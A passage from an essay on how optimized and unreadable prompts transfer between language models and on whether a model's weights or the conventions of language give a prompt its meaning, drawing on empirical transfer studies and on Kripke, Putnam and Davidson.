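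A fairer test compares a transferred string with the strings found on the target model itself. By this measure, the 70M model's strings do 8.7 worse on the 6.9B model, and the 6.9B model's strings do 4.7 worse on the 70M model. But the 410M model's strings transfer better to the 6.9B model (2.8 worse) than the 6.9B model's strings do to the 410M model (4.7 worse). Averaged over all the other Pythia models tested, strings from the 1B and 1.4B models transfer best (2.8 worse), compared with 4.4 for the 6.9B model and 7.6 for the 70M model.

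*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite pattern for two-token prompts that classify film reviews. Prompts from small models kept or improved their accuracy on large ones, while prompts from large models did much worse on small ones. Again, transferred prompts need to be compared with the target model's own. Prompts found on GPT-2-large fell from 88.1% accuracy on that model to 65.5% on distilGPT-2, the smallest model, but distilGPT-2's own prompts reached only 72.2%, a gap of 6.7 points. On GPT-2-large, distilGPT-2's prompts scored 12.7 points below the larger model's own. Both studies suggest that strings from the very smallest models do poorly on the largest, but neither supports a more general rule about size.

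Deng and colleagues also moved prompts between GPT-2, which continues text, and RoBERTa-large, which fills in missing words. With prompts found on GPT-2-medium, RoBERTa-large scored 90.5%, almost the same as with its own prompts (90.7%) and better than with a handwritten one (82.8%). However, the input still includes the review, so the prompt needs to convey little else.

### Strings that two models can translate back

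Duan and colleagues built transfer into the search. They looked for an unreadable version x of a text S that several models could turn back into S:

S′ = the x that maximizes the sum over models M and tasks t of log P_M(S | x, t)

Each task is an instruction, such as to translate the string into ordinary language. The search used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, which both proposed changes to single tokens at each step. The program converted the changed strings back to text so that each model could split them with its own tokenizer, then kept the version with the best combined score. In a check of the finished strings, a model translated 56% of those about invented facts and 66% of the arithmetic stories back word for word.

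Duan and colleagues then asked plain-English questions about 100 invented facts, such as a company's new packaging, and 100 short arithmetic stories. The five unseen models were two versions of Llama 3, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Form of the text | Facts: two search models | Facts: five unseen models | Arithmetic: two search models | Arithmetic: five unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
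| Shuffled words with symbols added | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Optimized | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

Arithmetic stories are a better test than questions about facts. Some of the factual questions only ask which company did something, so a model can answer them by finding the one company name in the string. To solve an arithmetic story, it has to work out which number belongs to which thing.

On arithmetic, the unseen models did better than the models used in the search. This is partly because they are stronger overall, but they also kept more of their plain-text accuracy, 61% compared with 42%. Llama-3-70B did best, at 75%. If the strings depended on quirks of Mistral's and Vicuna's weights, we would expect those two models to have the advantage.

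However, many of the original words remain, because the search starts from them. One story reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unreadable version still contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, among fragments of code. These strings are scrambled English with noise added, so their success on other models can't show that strings without conventional meaning carry over. The fact that results are much worse without those words also supports this interpretation.

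The search added something beyond the words themselves, since its strings scored 26 points higher than the shuffled versions on facts and 27 points higher on arithmetic. Part of this lead may come from clues to the kind of text. For example, Carly's string gained the word "algebra", which isn't in the story. But the search compares many candidates, so the best of many shuffles would be a fairer baseline than one random shuffle. The lead on arithmetic also shrank to 18 points when the models received the string in one message and the question in the next.

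A second baseline kept only the most influential words of each story. Llama-3-70B scored 24% when given 70% of the tokens. But the printed example leaves out the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem.

A model can interpret the strings without instruction tuning. Given eight solved examples in plain English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B correctly answered 38% and 42% of the unreadable arithmetic problems, about half their plain-text scores.

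### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also used unreadable strings as training data. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with good answers, shortened the instructions and replaced them with unreadable versions, but kept the answers in plain English. They trained three base models on this set and compared them with models trained on readable instructions, random tokens, or no instructions. The models' average scores on MixEval, a collection of question sets, were as follows.

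| Instructions in the training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unreadable | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Unreadable instructions worked almost as well as readable ones, but for at least the two smaller models, so did having no instructions, because a model can learn much of what it needs from the answers alone. Readable instructions added only 4.1 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.3 for Gemma, so matching them is weak evidence that the unreadable ones work. For Llama-3-70B, readable instructions added 12.9 points, and unreadable ones recovered 11.7 of those. When GPT-4o judged the models' responses in a separate comparison, training on unreadable instructions was again about as good as training on readable ones, while random and empty instructions did far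 worse.

The unreadable instructions therefore contain some information that models not used in the search can still use. There is no baseline trained on shuffled instructions, so we can't tell whether the words left in them are enough to explain this.

Another experiment suggests that the strings have regularities a model can learn. After training on unreadable arithmetic problems, models solved 31.8% of new ones on average, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable versions.

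### Which prompts generalize

The broadest test is in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), by Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues. They studied 15 older models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, BART and T5 families, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for 41 types of fact, such as a person's place of birth, and tested each model's prompts on the others.

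Accuracy usually fell when prompts were moved to another model, and it fell further between different types of model. Prompts found on BERT-base scored 50% on that model, 47% on BERT-large, 32% on T5-large and 5% on the smallest of the four GPT-2 models. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score 27%, although that strategy requires knowing which answer is most common.

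The unreadable prompts optimized on BERT-base still did better than handwritten English ones on the 14 other models, averaging 25% against 21%. Prompts optimized for each model averaged 31%. The handwritten prompts were again at a disadvantage because they weren't tuned, but much of what the search found on BERT-base was clearly useful on other models. Prompts from GPT-2-medium and T5-large transferred less well and scored below the handwritten ones.

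Rakotonirina and colleagues then had one model propose tokens and another choose among them. When BERT-base proposed and T5-large chose, the resulting prompts averaged 27% accuracy on the 13 models outside the pair, compared with 25% for prompts from BERT-base alone. Other pairings helped little or made things worse.

The researchers found mixed evidence for their expectation that the more general prompts would be closer to English. The share of real words rose from 82% to 86% in the better pairing, but it reached 89% in another pairing whose prompts generalized no better than those from BERT-base alone. Similarity in meaning to the handwritten prompts fell. Sensitivity to word order also fell slightly, but by less than the variation between shuffles. Across all 15 models, prompts from larger models tended to lose more accuracy on other models (a correlation of 0.6), which the researchers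 could not explain.

Continuous prompts don't carry over this directly, because separately trained models have no common way of representing text as vectors. So whatever carries over in an unreadable string must depend on its tokens as text.

### Readable prompts that fail on other models

Prompts made of ordinary language can also be specific to one model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) describes an experiment with worked examples that show a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. The researchers kept deleting pieces of the examples as long as the model still produced the same formulas, which removed 65% of the characters on average. They did this for six models and then tested each model's shortened prompts on the other five. Of the 30 combinations, 22 produced usable output, and eight reproduced the right formulas every time.

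The shortest prompts tended to transfer worst. Llama-3.3-70B's prompt had about 29 tokens and averaged 49% on other models, while Qwen-2.5-32B's had about 63 and failed on all five. With more random sampling, the same procedure produced a 97-token prompt for Qwen that averaged 93%. The link with length is tentative because each model supplied only one prompt per setting. It is plausible, though, since a prompt cut to the minimum that works on one model will often leave out something another model needs. Searches limited to ten tokens or fewer may also produce prompts that transfer poorly for this reason.

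Gains from tuning also carry over unevenly. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts optimized for one model lowered accuracy on others by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), how much a prompt helped with chess puzzles depended on both the source model and the model it was transferred to, and only one source model's prompt helped all seven of the others. The spurious prompts of Batorski and colleagues mostly scored a few points lower on other models. Which formats work best is also only weakly consistent across models, a finding that *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) takes as established.

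An optimized string may keep its meaning on a second model even if it performs worse there. The second model may have identified the task but not needed the tuning, just as advice that corrects one model's typical mistake doesn't help a model that doesn't make it.

### New versions of the same model

Prompts can also stop working when a company updates a model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They used the same two prompts for every version, one that asks for a grade directly and one that has the model work through a list of questions.

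When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with human grades under the direct prompt fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. Under the other prompt it rose slightly. Yu and colleagues say that the new model lost 28.0% of its predecessor's correct judgments with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the question list. (These figures must be shares of all judgments, because agreement under the direct prompt fell by about 21 points overall. The first loss is then nearly half of the judgments that had been correct.)

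The newer model still ordered the passages about as well as the older one but seems to have used the scale differently. The correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the first set and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the second. The words "highly relevant" don't specify a cutoff, so a new version can apply a different one. Smaller updates caused less disruption. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, lost only 2.3% under the direct prompt compared with version 3.7.

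*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) provides more direct evidence that updates affect how well models meet requirements the prompt doesn't state. It tested versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on both stated and unstated requirements. After updates, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

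A prompt's conventional meaning carries over between model versions better than the defaults a model applies where the prompt is silent, but those defaults still matter to anyone who relies on the output. The company behind *Prompt Migration* spent a couple of months on its first move to a new model.

### What the models share

Similar architecture can't explain transfer on its own, because Kervadec and colleagues' search found almost no prompts that worked on untrained models of the same architecture. It may still help, since prompts optimized for BERT-base lost less of their effectiveness on BERT-large than on GPT-2.

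Similar tokenizers probably help transfer too. AutoPrompt produces non-words such as "slalomgraphers", which different tokenizers split in different places. But the twins from Vicuna worked on Gemini Pro and GPT-4, which use other tokenizers, so an identical split isn't necessary. The result for Llama-2-7B-chat is less informative because that model and Vicuna-7B were tuned from the same base model, so transfer between them is consistent even with the weights hypothesis.

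The effect of overlapping training text is harder to isolate, because nearly all these models learned from large collections of web pages. Deng and colleagues transferred prompts between GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which work differently. But RoBERTa's training text included an imitation of GPT-2's, and both models split text into tokens in the same way, which makes the transfer less surprising. Models in the Pythia family share their training text, tokenizer and architecture.

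Leftover English is the simplest explanation for the two most striking results, the twins on commercial models and Duan and colleagues' strings. But the explanation has to include other languages too. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", a search that started from arbitrary tokens found a string containing "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and "использова" (most of a Russian word for "use"). Someone who knew both languages could probably guess the question. Both the language hypothesis and the training-text hypothesis can explain such remnants.

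Researchers would have to vary these causes one at a time to separate them. They could test the weights alone by comparing two models trained on the same text, with the same tokenizer and architecture but different random starting weights. If strings failed to carry over between the two, that would be strong evidence for the weights hypothesis. To test the role of leftover words, researchers would start from arbitrary tokens, exclude related words in every language, and try the resulting strings on models from other developers. If those strings still carried over, the language hypothesis would not obviously explain why.

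## Whether the weights supply a prompt's meaning, as an interpreter does for a program

Even if conventional meaning does not fix a prompt's effect, it doesn't follow that the weights give the prompt its meaning. In most programming languages, interpreters don't give programs their meaning, so the common comparison between prompts and programs lends this claim little support. The comparison is based on a program being only text until an interpreter or compiler puts it into effect, just as a prompt is only text until a model processes it.

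### How a program gets its meaning

Most widely used programming languages have a specification, a document that sets out what each construct must do. An implementation is a program that runs code in the language. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of compiling one C program with two compilers, GCC and Clang. The machine code will differ, but programmers expect both versions to do the same thing because a standards committee has defined C precisely. If the versions behave differently and the program follows C's rules, at least one compiler has a bug.

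Hardware can be wrong in the same way. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. People treated this as a fault in the chip, not as a different meaning of division, and Intel offered to replace the chips.

A specification can also leave part of a program's behaviour up to the compiler. The C standard doesn't specify the order in which a program must evaluate a function's arguments, so the order can differ between compilers. For "undefined behaviour", such as adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer can hold, the standard sets no requirements at all. A check of whether x + 1 is greater than x may therefore return true for every x with one compiler and false for the largest x with another, though both compilers conform to the standard. Programmers sometimes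 rely on what their compiler does in these cases, and their programs break when the compiler changes.

Some programming languages began without a specification. Ruby was released in 1995 but had no international standard until 2012, and for years its original interpreter was in practice its definition. This is the closest an interpreter comes to supplying the meaning of programs. Yet users could still report bugs, because they could compare the interpreter's behaviour with the documentation, the designer's stated aims and the way it handled similar code.

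The same text can also belong to two languages. The line `print(3/2)` is valid in both Python 2 and Python 3, but it prints 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3, which changed how "/" divides whole numbers. The result depends on the language as well as the text, but not on which machine runs it, since every correct implementation of Python 2 prints 1. Similarly, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and it has those meanings before anyone reads it.

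### What people mean by calling prompts programs

Several writers call prompts programs, but few make a claim about where meaning comes from. Guy, de Halleux and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts are Programs*, a post for the programming-language research group SIGPLAN, mainly discuss system prompts that software uses repeatedly. Their example gives the model a sentence and a word from it, and asks for the word's part of speech. They describe the model as the engine that interprets the prompt, and warn that this engine is not deterministic and that a new model may require a new prompt. They conclude from this that prompts need the same testing and maintenance as other software.

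Their example also shows that a clear prompt can allow more than one correct answer. The prompt doesn't specify which set of labels to use, so both "noun" and "NN", a common code for a singular noun, would be correct for "hat". Two models that use different labels give the prompt different functional meanings, but neither has misinterpreted it. Similarly, two C compilers can evaluate a function's arguments in different orders and both be correct.

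Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, use a narrower definition, counting a prompt as a program only if it accepts varying inputs and runs inside other software. This excludes a single request in a chat. They interviewed 20 developers and found that even people who had written dozens of prompts struggled to predict what a model would do with one. An experienced C programmer can usually predict a program's behavior better than that by reading the code, so this finding gives some support to the weights hypothesis. But ordinary software can be unpredictable too. Reiter (2026) notes that adding a rule to a prompt to fix one failure sometimes causes new ones, much as fixing a bug in conventional code does.

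A more theoretical version comes from Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, an article in the magazine ACM Queue that treats language models as "neural computers". Meijer borrows a notation that computer scientists use to define programming languages. Write q → t if t is a possible next token after the text q, and q ⇒ r if r is a possible complete answer to q. Apart from a rule for stopping, one rule is enough:

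if q → t and qt ⇒ r, then q ⇒ tr

In words, if the model can produce t next, and can then complete the longer text with r, it can answer q with t followed by r. This rule is the same for every model, so it doesn't define what a particular prompt means. Everything that distinguishes one prompt from another is in the arrow →, which the weights determine and the notation doesn't explain. For Meijer, the "source code" is also the series of steps and tool requests that the model writes in response to the user's question, not the question itself.

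In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet also distinguishes the prompt from the program. He compares a model to a database of millions of "vector programs", transformations learned in training, and a prompt to a search query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" selects the program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs. Different wording selects a slightly different program, so people have to experiment with prompts. Chollet argues that they would not need to if models actually understood requests.

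That goes too far, since people also respond differently to "rewrite" and "rephrase", and teachers revise exam questions that their students misread. Chollet's picture also predicts that similar prompts select similar programs, which fits small changes in the output better than the large jump in accuracy in the colon example. Chollet presents the database only as one useful mental model among several.

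### The missing specification

No document sets out what a model must do with "Describe the star formation process." The work that comes closest specifies how prompts interact with other code. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents Nightjar, a system in which a prompt inside a Python program can use the program's variables. A formal specification defines the requests a model can make, such as reading a variable or leaving a loop, and how the software must respond. In one example, the prompt asks the model to leave the loop if the user's query indicates that it should end, and the user types "Exit, please." The specification doesn't define whether those words mean the loop should end. The model has to judge that from their meaning in English, and it can be right or wrong.

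English had speakers long before there were language models, and developers train instruction-tuned models to respond to requests as those speakers would expect. A readable prompt therefore has a standard of meaning that predates the model, even though no committee wrote it down. Someone who thinks the weights supply the meaning could compare prompts to early Ruby programs, with each model defining its own language, but the two cases differ because Ruby's interpreter came before its community of programmers. The O'Reilly essay, which is about image generators, suggests that users may also come to expect a prompt to work similarly on a new version or a competing product, and that developers will have to take those expectations into account.

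With English as the unwritten standard, the comparison with programs looks like this.

| Case in programming | What settles the result | Nearest case among prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two C programs that differ only in the spacing between symbols | The standard, under which they must behave alike | Format variants |
| The order in which C evaluates a function's arguments | The compiler, within limits that the standard sets | A request that doesn't say which labels to use |
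| Adding 1 to the largest signed integer in C | The compiler, without any limits | An unreadable string |
| `print(3/2)` | Whether the text is Python 2 or Python 3 | A word such as "gift" that belongs to two languages |

A C compiler whose results changed with a program's spacing would have a bug, because the C standard defines what the program means. The standard sets no requirements for undefined behaviour, so even if one compiler handles it reliably, that doesn't show that ordinary C programs get their meaning from the compiler. English likewise sets no requirement for the reply to "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", so Vicuna-7B's reply is neither correct nor incorrect by the rules of English. On this reading, the comparison with programs counts against the conclusion people use it to support, that the weights supply a prompt's meaning.

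The comparison is weaker for prompts that are only partly readable, such as "Great country compare Chinese culture diff", a fragment from another of the optimized prompts. Most readers could half understand it, but nobody has the authority to rule on whether it is well defined, as the C committee can for a program.

### Every text needs a reader

Another problem is that the conclusion may be true of all writing. A recipe has no effect until someone cooks from it, and two cooks will produce different cakes. If "the weights supply the meaning" means only that a prompt has its effect through a model, the claim is true but isn't specific to prompts.

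We can separate three claims. Let c(p) be the conventional meaning of a prompt p, and let P_W(d | p) be the probability that a model with weights W outputs d when given p.

- P_W(d | p) depends on W.
- Two prompts with the same c(p) can have different distributions P_W(d | p).
- Knowing c(p) tells us little about P_W(d | p) in a model we have not tried.

The distribution of a model's outputs depends on its weights, and the formatting experiments show that prompts with the same conventional meaning can have different distributions. But the weights would supply the meaning instead of the language only if nobody could predict what a prompt will produce without knowing the particular model, and that is false for ordinary requests to instruction-tuned models. A person who has never used a particular model can confidently predict that a request to describe star formation will produce a text about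 stars.

The claim does hold for some narrower features of the output. The conventional meaning of a prompt doesn't indicate which separator will give the highest accuracy, and even the ranking of formats on LLaMA-2-7B barely predicted their ranking on LLaMA-2-13B. These differences matter to developers, but they occur within a subject and kind of answer that the request has largely determined.

One could measure how large this remainder is by comparing two averages:

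remainder = average KL divergence between two formats of one request / average KL divergence between two requests in one format

A value near 0 would mean that the request affects the output far more than its format does, and a value near 1 would mean that changing the format alters the output as much as asking for something else. The measure would somewhat overstate the effect of format, because a model may reasonably copy the style of its prompt.

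### Conventions inside the weights

Training on human text could have put the conventions of the language into the weights, so the language and the weights may not be competing sources of a prompt's meaning.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how a model can come to represent the two senses of "racket", sports equipment and noise, differently. Training pushes the model's vector for the word in one direction when it appears near "tennis" and "serve" and in another when it appears near "din" and "banging", because each direction helps the model predict the surrounding words. Something similar must be true of the brain of anyone who has learned English, and we don't usually say that the brain, rather than the language, gives "racket" its meaning.

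A model can embody a convention without taking part in it. On Lewis's account, taking part involves coordinating with other people. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. Their paper is about text that models produce, but it is easier to argue that prompts have meaning, because their writer is usually a person who takes part in the conventions of the language.

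The best reply is that training puts more than conventions into the weights. In web text, "wiki" often appears close to encyclopedia articles, but no rule of English makes it a request for one. Training rewards the model for learning both kinds of regularity without marking which is which. The resulting combination could therefore be unique to one model, even if every regularity in it came from people. Stone and Stojnić accept that some inputs, known as glitch tokens, can reliably trigger faulty behaviour, but they regard these as exceptions, like human slips of the tongue.

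Influences other than the conventions of language may be exceptions or a normal part of how a model processes a prompt, depending on how often they matter. If the conventions mattered most, we would expect a model to get better at ignoring irrelevant differences as it got better at understanding text, and training on varied templates has had that effect in small models. The large differences in results between formats in older base models suggest that the other influences can still matter a great deal. For the philosophical question, it is enough that an effect can come from the weights and still be explained by the language.

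### How many strings there are to choose from

Unreadable prompts look less mysterious once one counts the possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of ten-token strings is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

There are so many possible prompts that it would be surprising if none had a given effect. Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia produce a particular continuation, usually of about eight tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible eight-token continuations. When a model always chooses its most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one of them. On average, 50,000², or 2.5 billion, ten-token prompts lead to each continuation.

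This is only an average, so a particular continuation may have no such prompt. But models seldom produce gibberish, so sensible continuations probably get far more than an equal share of the prompts. An odd string that produces a sensible sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model has a private language.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) offers a useful comparison, in which ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail is not about Peano. Someone who searched through 10⁴⁷ trails would find many such "sentences" but would learn nothing about ants from them.

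We also need to explain how researchers found these strings, not just why they exist. If 2.5 billion strings out of 10⁴⁷ work, only about one in 4 × 10³⁷ does, so testing strings at random would practically never find one. GCG succeeds because changing one token at a time brings the output gradually closer to the target. This means strings that resemble a working prompt must often have part of its effect, which counting alone gives no reason to expect.

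Luck doesn't explain a prompt that works for many inputs either. Kervadec and colleagues' five-token prompts had to produce the right answer for each of a list of places or other subjects. There are 50,000⁵ such strings, enough to expect about one to give five arbitrary answers correctly by chance, but not enough to expect one that gives hundreds. Chance successes could be more likely when many subjects share an answer, as when many places are on the same continent. But the search almost always failed on untrained copies of the model, even though it had just as many strings to choose from.

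Counting also doesn't predict which tokens the search will find. If luck explained the result, a string for star formation would be no more likely to contain most of the word "astronomy" than most of "gastronomy". These facts depend on what the model learned, and they fit the training-text hypothesis at least as well as the weights hypothesis.

### If the effect is the meaning, a model cannot misread

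The two bodies of evidence depend on different ideas of meaning. When Sclar and colleagues report an accuracy of 4.3%, they count the other 95.7% of the answers as mistakes. An answer can be a mistake only if the prompt required a different one, and people decide what the prompt required by reading the instruction, the examples and the labels. But anyone who says the star-formation string means "Describe the star formation process" in Vicuna-7B is equating the string's meaning with its effect on the model.

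Suppose we identify meaning with effect in both cases. The prompt's meaning is then P_W, and so is the model's response to it, which makes the distance between them

KL(P_W ‖ P_W) = 0

for every prompt and every model. No model could ever misread anything. The version of the prompt with colons would simply mean something other than the version with spaces, and LLaMA-2-7B would have responded perfectly to both.

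Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on how philosophical theories of meaning apply to AI, point out the same problem for image recognition. A few pieces of coloured tape can stop a system from recognizing a stop sign. Researchers call this misclassification, but that is accurate only if the system was detecting stop signs in the first place. If it was detecting a complicated pattern of pixels that usually occurs in pictures of stop signs, it made no mistake.

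A defender of the argument has a good answer to part of this. The defender can accept an opponent's idea that prompts have conventional meanings for the sake of argument, then use the formatting evidence to show that those meanings don't determine the prompts' effects. This is consistent, and it doesn't require the defender to believe that conventional meaning is the only kind.

But the answer protects only the negative conclusion. To claim that the weights supply the meaning, the defender has to identify meaning with effect, or at least with something in the weights that determines the effect, and then the model could never get a prompt's meaning wrong. Philosophers have discussed a very similar problem about people since 1982.

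### Kripke's problem about rules

That year Saul Kripke published a book on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person always meant a different function, "quus":

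x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one.

The obvious reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum. A prompt's functional meaning is also a fact about dispositions, since P_W(d | p) describes what a model is disposed to do with the prompt. Kripke's objections to this view therefore apply directly to the claim that a prompt's meaning is its functional meaning.

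One objection is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia describes a person who always forgets to carry and gives 28 for 19 + 19. If dispositions fix meaning, this person uses "plus" to mean a strange function for which 28 is correct. T0++, the older instruction-tuned model that Webson and Pavlick tested, is a real example. When they put "Is that grammatically correct?" between two sentences, it mostly judged whether the second followed from the first. If a prompt's meaning is its effect, the question meant "Does it follow?" in T0++, and the model answered it rather well. Webson and Pavlick could describe the prompt as misleading only because they knew what the question means in English.

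Another objection is that dispositions are finite, while the rule for addition covers numbers of any size. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this to language models. Models that had learned to add numbers up to a certain length scored close to 100% at those lengths, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier work often extended the range without removing the collapse. The models' behaviour fits a rule much like quus, where "+" means addition up to a certain length and something else after that. We call the answers for longer numbers wrong because we already take "+" to mean addition.

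Kripke adds that meaning concerns what a person *should* answer, whereas a disposition concerns only what the person *will* answer. Appealing to machinery doesn't help, because a real calculator can break down, and its wiring alone doesn't determine what counts as a fault. That depends on how someone intended it to work.

### Better versions of the dispositional view

Defenders of the view that dispositions determine meaning have tried to account for mistakes. According to the encyclopedia, Jared Warren proposes that meaning depends on how someone is reliably disposed to answer in normal conditions, so not when drunk or exhausted, for example. On this view, the person who answers 125 when clear-headed and 5 when drunk still means addition.

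The best version of the view that weights supply a prompt's meaning could define that meaning as whatever the model does with the prompt in most ordinary formats. If a model gives one answer under eleven templates and a different answer under the twelfth, the twelfth answer then counts as a misreading by the model's own standard, and we can judge this without consulting the dictionary meanings of the words.

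The difficulty is deciding which twelve templates belong together. Researchers usually group templates that they read as making the same request, which relies on conventional meaning. The defender could instead group prompts by how similar their effects are in the model, but then a template with a different effect would fall outside the group and no longer count as misread. The encyclopedia raises a related objection to Warren, that we may be unable to say which conditions are normal without already assuming that the person means addition. Stable misreadings like T0++'s are a further problem because they also occur in normal conditions.

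Lewis proposed instead that when several interpretations fit what someone does, we should choose the most natural one. Adding is more natural than quadding, because the quadder changes course at 57 for no reason. Similarly, "sort the passages by stereotype, unless there is a colon" is an oddly arbitrary task, so it is more reasonable to say that LLaMA-2-7B was attempting the ordinary task and failing. The philosopher Paul Boghossian has questioned whether any notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if one does, Lewis's solution relies on a standard that doesn't come from the weights.

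Kripke's own solution relies on other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with ours. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that no fact about an isolated system determines which continuation is correct. A machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you.

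Barman and colleagues point out that a model under test doesn't take part in such a practice. It is tested on a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This fits the formatting experiments, because the people who labelled the data had settled the right answers before LLaMA-2-7B was tested on differently formatted prompts. Models do receive some correction, since users complain about bad responses and developers use human judgments in further training. These corrections change the model's weights, so the weights are a means of enforcing the community's standard rather than its source.

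### Meaning that depends on the outside world

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what some words refer to depends on more than what is inside the speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen retell his best-known example, Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, speakers on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has used it for.

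Suppose engineers on both planets train a model on texts that are identical letter for letter and get identical weights. A prompt about water will have the same functional meaning in both models, but it will be about a different liquid on each planet. If Putnam is right, a prompt's meaning depends on more than the weights and the distribution over outputs.

Mandelkern and Linzen defend the idea that a model's own words can refer to things with the example of Luke, who has read only one line about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same line is in a similar position if it belongs to that community in the relevant sense. They leave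 open whether it does, but warn against asking more of models than we ask of children. The question is simpler for prompts, because the person who types "Peano" already belongs to the community, whether or not the model does.

Cappelen and Dever also look for meaning outside the system, and contrast neural networks with ordinary programs. They give a short Python program that reports whether a number is prime. Its output "5009 is a prime number" means what it does because the program tried to divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008 and failed. They don't expect to find a comparable explanation in a neural network's weights. They think the network's outputs get their meaning largely from its history and its place in society, as human words do. This view is nearly the opposite of the interpreter comparison, because it makes the details of the computation matter less for a neural network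 than for a program.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that the usual accounts of reference may apply to models without change, while Cappelen and Dever think that those accounts need revising because they are too closely tied to human beings. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever go further in a 2025 book and describe ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reply that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention could be in such a system, and they think that words can have their ordinary meaning without such an intention.

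Someone who thinks the weights supply a prompt's meaning can accept these points about reference and still say they make no practical difference. The models on Earth and Twin Earth produce the same text, and a developer testing a prompt wants to know what text it will produce. That is a good reason to study functional meaning, but it doesn't rule out the prompt having another kind of meaning.

### How much the reader contributes

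Davidson's account leaves more to the reader than the others do, because understanding depends on a passing theory that the conventions of the language don't settle. No other major theory of meaning comes as close to the idea that the interpreter supplies the meaning.

Stone and Stojnić treat slips differently. Suppose someone who is thinking of cats says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." In their view, the sentence is about rats and is false, and the speaker would lose the point in a quiz. In a similar example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm," which was meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The nurse did not invent that meaning; it was the public meaning of the words, even though the doctor intended something else.

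The two views differ on a prompt that begins "Which off the following". For Davidson, "off" can mean "of" on that occasion. Stone and Stojnić hold that the meaning depends on which word the writer's mind selected, so the word may still be "of" if the writer mistyped it, but not if the writer confused the two words. On both views the reader can be wrong. Davidson requires the reader's interpretation to match the one the writer intended and could reasonably expect. The model that switched its answer from "wind" to "snow" because of the typo arguably failed that requirement.

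The star-formation string may meet Davidson's condition for meaning when someone who knows its effect types it into Vicuna-7B. It could then mean "Describe the star formation process" between that person and the model, if a model can share such an understanding. The string would still mean nothing as a sentence to a reader who didn't know about the experiment.
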